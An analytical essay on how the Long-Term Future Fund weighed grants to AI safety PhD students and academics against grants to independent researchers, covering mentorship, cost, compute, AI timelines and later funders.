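In early 2021 the LTFF gave Reber a first grant of $3,273 to build an experimental demonstration of a cautious AI agent that the Oxford researcher Michael Cohen had helped design. Reber soon stopped working with Cohen, and the fund paid James Bernardi $28,320 to take over the project. Against this background, Hubinger decided later that year to help Reber study but not to buy out Reber's teaching.

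Most academic grants have no such follow-up. The managers usually wrote their reasons when they made a grant, years before a student could finish a PhD. From mid-2021 grantees could also decline a public report. Bergal and colleagues explained that by the end of that year there were too many grants for the managers to write at length about each. Linchuan Zhang, who wrote the later report on Mukobi, warned that the grants it highlighted were probably not typical.

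The managers also showed each write-up to the grantee before publishing it. This could have discouraged criticism, although they sometimes still published blunt remarks, as in Englander's write-up. Anonymous grants were even harder for donors to follow up. By 2024 Zhang liked them slightly less than before, because he suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity only because having a public funding source could be annoying. At least one other manager disagreed.

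## Was the money better spent on academics or on independent researchers?

The LTFF funded a lot of independent research compared with other donors. At its December 2020 AMA, the fund's managers disagreed about how good an idea this was. Adam Gleave thought most independent researchers would get more done in an organisation, so he wanted a stronger case before funding them. He said some other managers believed the opposite because they thought academic and industry laboratories had bad incentives.

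Gleave listed this among the questions he most wanted to understand better. He thought case studies of major breakthroughs and research on academic funding might help, but he didn't expect a definitive answer.

### The managers' reasons

Gleave's main concern was mentorship. He had seen research taught successfully only through apprenticeship, such as a PhD, a residency or a place on an experienced team. AI safety organisations were growing too slowly to train everyone who wanted to join the field, so he suggested that newcomers do a well-supervised PhD on any AI topic, then move to an organisation doing more important work. He said this was probably the best way to absorb most of the extra junior people, although they would take three to five years to become available.

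Gleave still supported independent grants for people who were nearly ready for a job. Employers avoid promising but risky candidates because firing people hurts morale and trial periods take a lot of supervisors' time. A grant gave these candidates time to build a portfolio. But Gleave was wary of a field in which a large share of researchers worked alone for years. He expected the share of the fund's grants going to individuals to fall eventually, and guessed that within three to seven years organisations would begin growing faster than the supply of new people.

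Asya Bergal was more enthusiastic about independent grants. Linda Linsefors, a participant who was trying to build a community of independent researchers, pointed out that even entry-level jobs in AI safety were very competitive. A rejection was therefore weak evidence that someone couldn't do good work. Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason for the enthusiasm. Bergal also liked paying capable people to find out whether AI safety research suited them, because if one of them turned out to be good, the fund would in a sense have paid for a lifetime of research.

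Gleave largely accepted the point about competition. He often saw AI PhD programmes reject extremely talented people who he was sure would have received offers a few years earlier. This competition also limited his own proposal, because a PhD was an option only for newcomers who won a place.

In the same Long-Term Future Fund AMA, Oliver Habryka based his case mostly on gaps in funding. Open Philanthropy rarely made grants below about $300,000, and many donors disliked giving to individuals, partly for tax reasons. Habryka thought that without the LTFF, people would struggle to find money to start a project or enter a new field. If Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had not existed, much more of the LTFF's money would have gone to established organisations.

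Habryka also thought much longtermist research suited individuals or small teams, who could explore many directions and share their work on sites such as the EA Forum. He compared this to how funders often support academics. The comparison is imperfect, because an academic who wins a research grant usually already has a salary, colleagues and a department.

Gleave and Habryka were partly answering different questions. Gleave asked where a researcher would do the best work, while Habryka asked where the LTFF's money would make the most difference. Someone might be more productive at a university, but if no university had offered them a post, funding them as an independent researcher might still be a better use of the fund's money.

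### Objections from other participants

Linsefors doubted that people needed a mentor in AI safety. The founders of the first AI safety organisations had not had one, and independent researchers in 2020 had more support than they did. This shows that good work was possible without a safety mentor, but it is weaker evidence about the typical newcomer, because people who tried to work alone and gave up are much harder to notice than successful founders.

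Linsefors also argued that a PhD student working on AI safety in an ordinary department was "sorta an independent researcher". If nobody nearby works on safety, the student must judge alone which problems matter. Topping up that student's stipend might therefore be quite similar to funding an independent researcher, although the student's supervisor could still teach general research skills. David Krueger's lab at Cambridge, which the LTFF helped to start, offered guidance both on which safety problems matter and on general research skills.

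Even so, Linsefors thought it might help the field's reputation if most AI safety researchers belonged to universities or other respected organisations. But Linsefors wanted a minority to stay free of the pressures at those organisations, and worried that fierce competition for jobs would make people put their careers first.

Ozzie Gooen, who later served the LTFF as a guest manager, made the harshest criticism of graduate school. Gooen agreed with Gleave's suggestion about PhDs but felt bad about it. Many AI programmes seemed decent to Gooen, who thought that graduate school in philosophy, parts of economics and fields related to biology could be slow and demotivating, and that it occasionally caused serious long-term psychological problems. Gooen also thought it was often distracting or actively harmful for alignment work. These were impressions, but they concerned fields in which the LTFF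 funded students, including Richard Ngo in philosophy and Joel Becker in economics.

### Supervision and freedom

Gleave later made a fuller case for PhDs with Ortega and McGowan in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. They limit their argument to those who want to become research leads, the people who develop new research directions and choose which ideas to pursue. They think other jobs are better preparation for most roles in AI safety.

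The argument depends on how often a researcher gets feedback. Testing an idea might take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week could get about 25 judgements in the time an unsupervised researcher takes to test one. Gleave and his co-authors think most people need at least an hour of mentorship every two weeks. They expect isolation to harm researchers less in fields where experiments give quick results, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

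The LTFF wanted independent applicants to have mentors too. At the fund's second AMA, in 2023, someone asked Zhang and the other managers what they looked for in junior researchers seeking independent grants in AI governance. Zhang named experience doing fairly independent research and access to good mentors, which Zhang said made people less likely to become directionless or depressed.

Not every PhD student gets the supervision that Gleave has in mind. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left an AI safety PhD in Germany, describes students who often work alone, may meet their supervisor once a week, and might have a supervisor who isn't an expert in their topic. A funder could ask the supervisor's current students about this before making a grant.

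PhD students have more time than independent researchers to pursue ambitious ideas. Gleave and colleagues write that a student is more or less guaranteed funding for three to five years, long enough to try two or more. An independent researcher on a one-year grant has to think about the next application much sooner. But students need papers that reviewers will accept, and some universities hire them for a particular project.

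A commenter on Gleave's essay made a more serious complaint, that many PhDs teach bad research methods and obscure writing, and that some give students incentives to commit fraud. Someone replied that applicants should indeed avoid such laboratories, but argued that even an imperfect PhD instils useful habits that researchers without a PhD or close mentorship often neglected, such as repeating experiments and reporting uncertainty.

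Gleave and his co-authors concede that a PhD teaches students to predict whether a project will work but does very little to teach them to judge whether the result would make AI safer, a weakness that mattered more to the LTFF. Students have to learn this judgment from safety researchers, in their own department or at workshops and internships elsewhere.

Universities' limited computing power has become a stronger argument against them since 2020. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips. Gleave told the publication that academic computer science "is not structured to support that", and Krueger said many researchers felt they had to join a company to work on the best models. Academics can still build tests for AI systems or study smaller models.

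But this is an argument for joining a company, since an independent researcher has no more access to a leading developer's unreleased models than a student does, and may have fewer chips. Several other criticisms of PhDs also compare them with jobs in industry. Bhalgat, in *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, argues that three or four years as a research engineer can be more relevant than a four-year PhD, especially where access to data and computing limits what people can do. *What's the causal effect of a PhD?* recommends research jobs in industry to most people. Neither comparison shows that the LTFF should have preferred independent researchers.

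### Cost, accountability and other funders

An independent researcher usually cost the LTFF more per year than a student. The fund's *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (December 2024) estimates that $1 million paid for about ten person-years of work. At the rates the fund paid for Hunar Batra and Cole Wyeth, the same sum would have covered 15 to 20 years of PhD study, and top-ups cost even less.

But a student spends part of each year on courses, teaching or research unrelated to safety, while an independent researcher can work full-time on the project the fund chose. If a student costs $50,000 a year and spends only half their time on relevant research, a full year of that research costs $100,000, about the same as a year of an independent researcher's work.

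Universities also provided some of the oversight that the LTFF couldn't. Gleave said in 2020 that many grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation. A student's supervisor sees the work regularly, and examiners eventually assess it. But they judge it by academic standards, so a student could satisfy them without doing anything useful for AI safety.

Independent researchers had fewer sources of funding than academics. Bergal, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2023 that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied there. PhD students often had other options, as Gleave had noted, so a grant to an independent researcher was more likely to determine whether the work happened.

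*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* notes one advantage of the academic route. Someone who cares about AI safety and takes a PhD place may displace a student who would have worked on something else, whereas a safety organisation that rejected the same person would probably hire another safety researcher. The LTFF deserves credit for this benefit only if its grant helped the person take up the place.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, from August 2023, is the clearest evidence of how the fund itself weighed academics against independent researchers. It describes fictional grants, which the fund's managers created by modifying and blending real applications. They grouped the grants by how much money the fund would need over six months before it would make them.

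With only $100,000, the fund would still have paid $55,000 for a highly recommended computer science PhD graduate to do independent research for a year. With $1 million, it would have added $120,000 for a machine learning PhD graduate to work on interpretability and $7,500 for a physics PhD student to spend four months moving into AI safety. It would have funded two master's degrees, for $12,000 and $75,000, only if it had $10 million, which was more than it had ever spent in six months.

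The examples seem to favour independent work. The $1 million group also includes $32,000 for a former research manager to spend a four-month sabbatical exploring a career in independent research. But both year-long research stipends in the top two groups were for people with PhDs. The fund was much less keen on independent research by new graduates. Zhang wrote that a typical application from a new graduate of a leading university, with a proposal the managers didn't find compelling, would have fallen slightly below the threshold used until July 2023. The ranking is rough, because the managers chose a few applications at random and left out most details about the applicants.

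### Academics outside effective altruism

At the 2023 AMA, Daniel Eth gave another reason to support academics. He said many researchers, particularly in universities, might be willing to work on alignment but disliked effective altruism or the rationality community, a related movement concerned with clear thinking and AI risk. Eth valued both communities but didn't want them to be almost the only ways into the field.

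The LTFF could not easily reach such people through open applications alone. Caleb Parikh looked at how roughly 200 applicants had heard of the fund, and estimated that 50–60% did so through the effective altruism community and another 10–15% through AI safety or effective altruism programmes.

Paying an existing member of the community to do a PhD would have done little to change this. A grant to a professor who recruited other students, as Gleave had hoped Krueger would, might have done more. A teaching buyout for an academic with no ties to effective altruism could also have helped, but only if they were willing to take the fund's money.

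### Starting a PhD when time may be short

A student who begins a five-year PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. If transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) arrives before then, the student may graduate too late to influence how people build it. Gleave and his co-authors accept that becoming a research lead looks unattractive to someone who expects transformative AI within five years. If it takes ten years, they write, the student would still have about five left to contribute.

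A commenter objected that "within ten years" could also mean next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD made someone's research three times as good, they could spend half as many years on it and still contribute more.

A simple model can test this reply. Suppose that the yearly chance of transformative AI stays constant, and that it has a 50% chance of arriving within h years. Suppose also that safety research has no value afterwards and that a PhD lasting d years produces nothing useful along the way. The chance that the student graduates in time is 2^(−d/h). The PhD is therefore worthwhile only if it multiplies the value of each later year of research by more than:

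2^(d/h)

The table applies this to a five-year PhD. The last column assumes that research during the PhD is half as valuable as the research the same person would otherwise have done.

| Years until the chance of arrival reaches 50% | Improvement needed if PhD research has no value | Improvement needed if PhD research has half the usual value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
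| 2 | 5.7 times | 3.3 times |

A threefold improvement would justify the PhD in the first two rows but not the third. The model favors PhDs by assuming that people who skip one never get better at research. It also weights every year equally, although early work may matter more while a field is small.

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that personal fit usually matters more than how soon advanced AI is expected. But it says that very short timelines do make PhDs look worse. This is partly because such timelines are more likely if today's leading methods are enough to build advanced AI, and academics find it harder to work on leading models.

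This argument applies mainly to new PhDs. A teaching buyout lets a lecturer do more research the same term. A top-up for a student near the end of a PhD, or a postdoc for someone already trained, also pays for work in the near future. Short timelines would therefore have favoured these grants over new PhD scholarships, provided the research was relevant to safety.

### Funding after the LTFF

By 2026, independent researchers had more places to apply than when Habryka made his case. Parikh wrote in EA Funds' closing announcement that other grantmakers now ran large programmes for technical AI safety and career changes, but he didn't mention one specifically for PhDs or postdocs. Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, expected to distribute $15–25 million in its first round and to hold another round about every three months. Individuals could apply. Its funders included Jaan Tallinn and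 Dustin Moskovitz, technology entrepreneurs who were already major donors in AI safety.

Universities are still an important source of money for people starting a research career. Someone who replied to *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* said that a PhD was the easiest way for anyone without one to get research funding.

The Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, has different priorities. Lowe Lundin wrote in the EA Funds launch post that "what's scarce is organizations". Lundin expects much more money to reach AI safety, and thinks the field has too few organisations that could hire people and put the money to use. Individuals can already apply for many fellowships, courses and training grants, but founders have much less support. The new fund therefore wants to make small early grants, since a first $25,000 can determine whether a pilot project happens.

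Gleave had also seen a shortage of places in organisations in 2020, and he proposed training more people through PhDs while the organisations grew. Lundin mentions PhDs only when explaining why the fund should reply quickly, warning that applicants who can't get money in time may have to choose "safer options" such as a PhD or a secure job that might do less good.

However, researchers who choose a PhD instead can't start quickly. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024, said that readers who applied immediately would not start until about September 2025. Anyone who missed that round would have to wait until September 2026.
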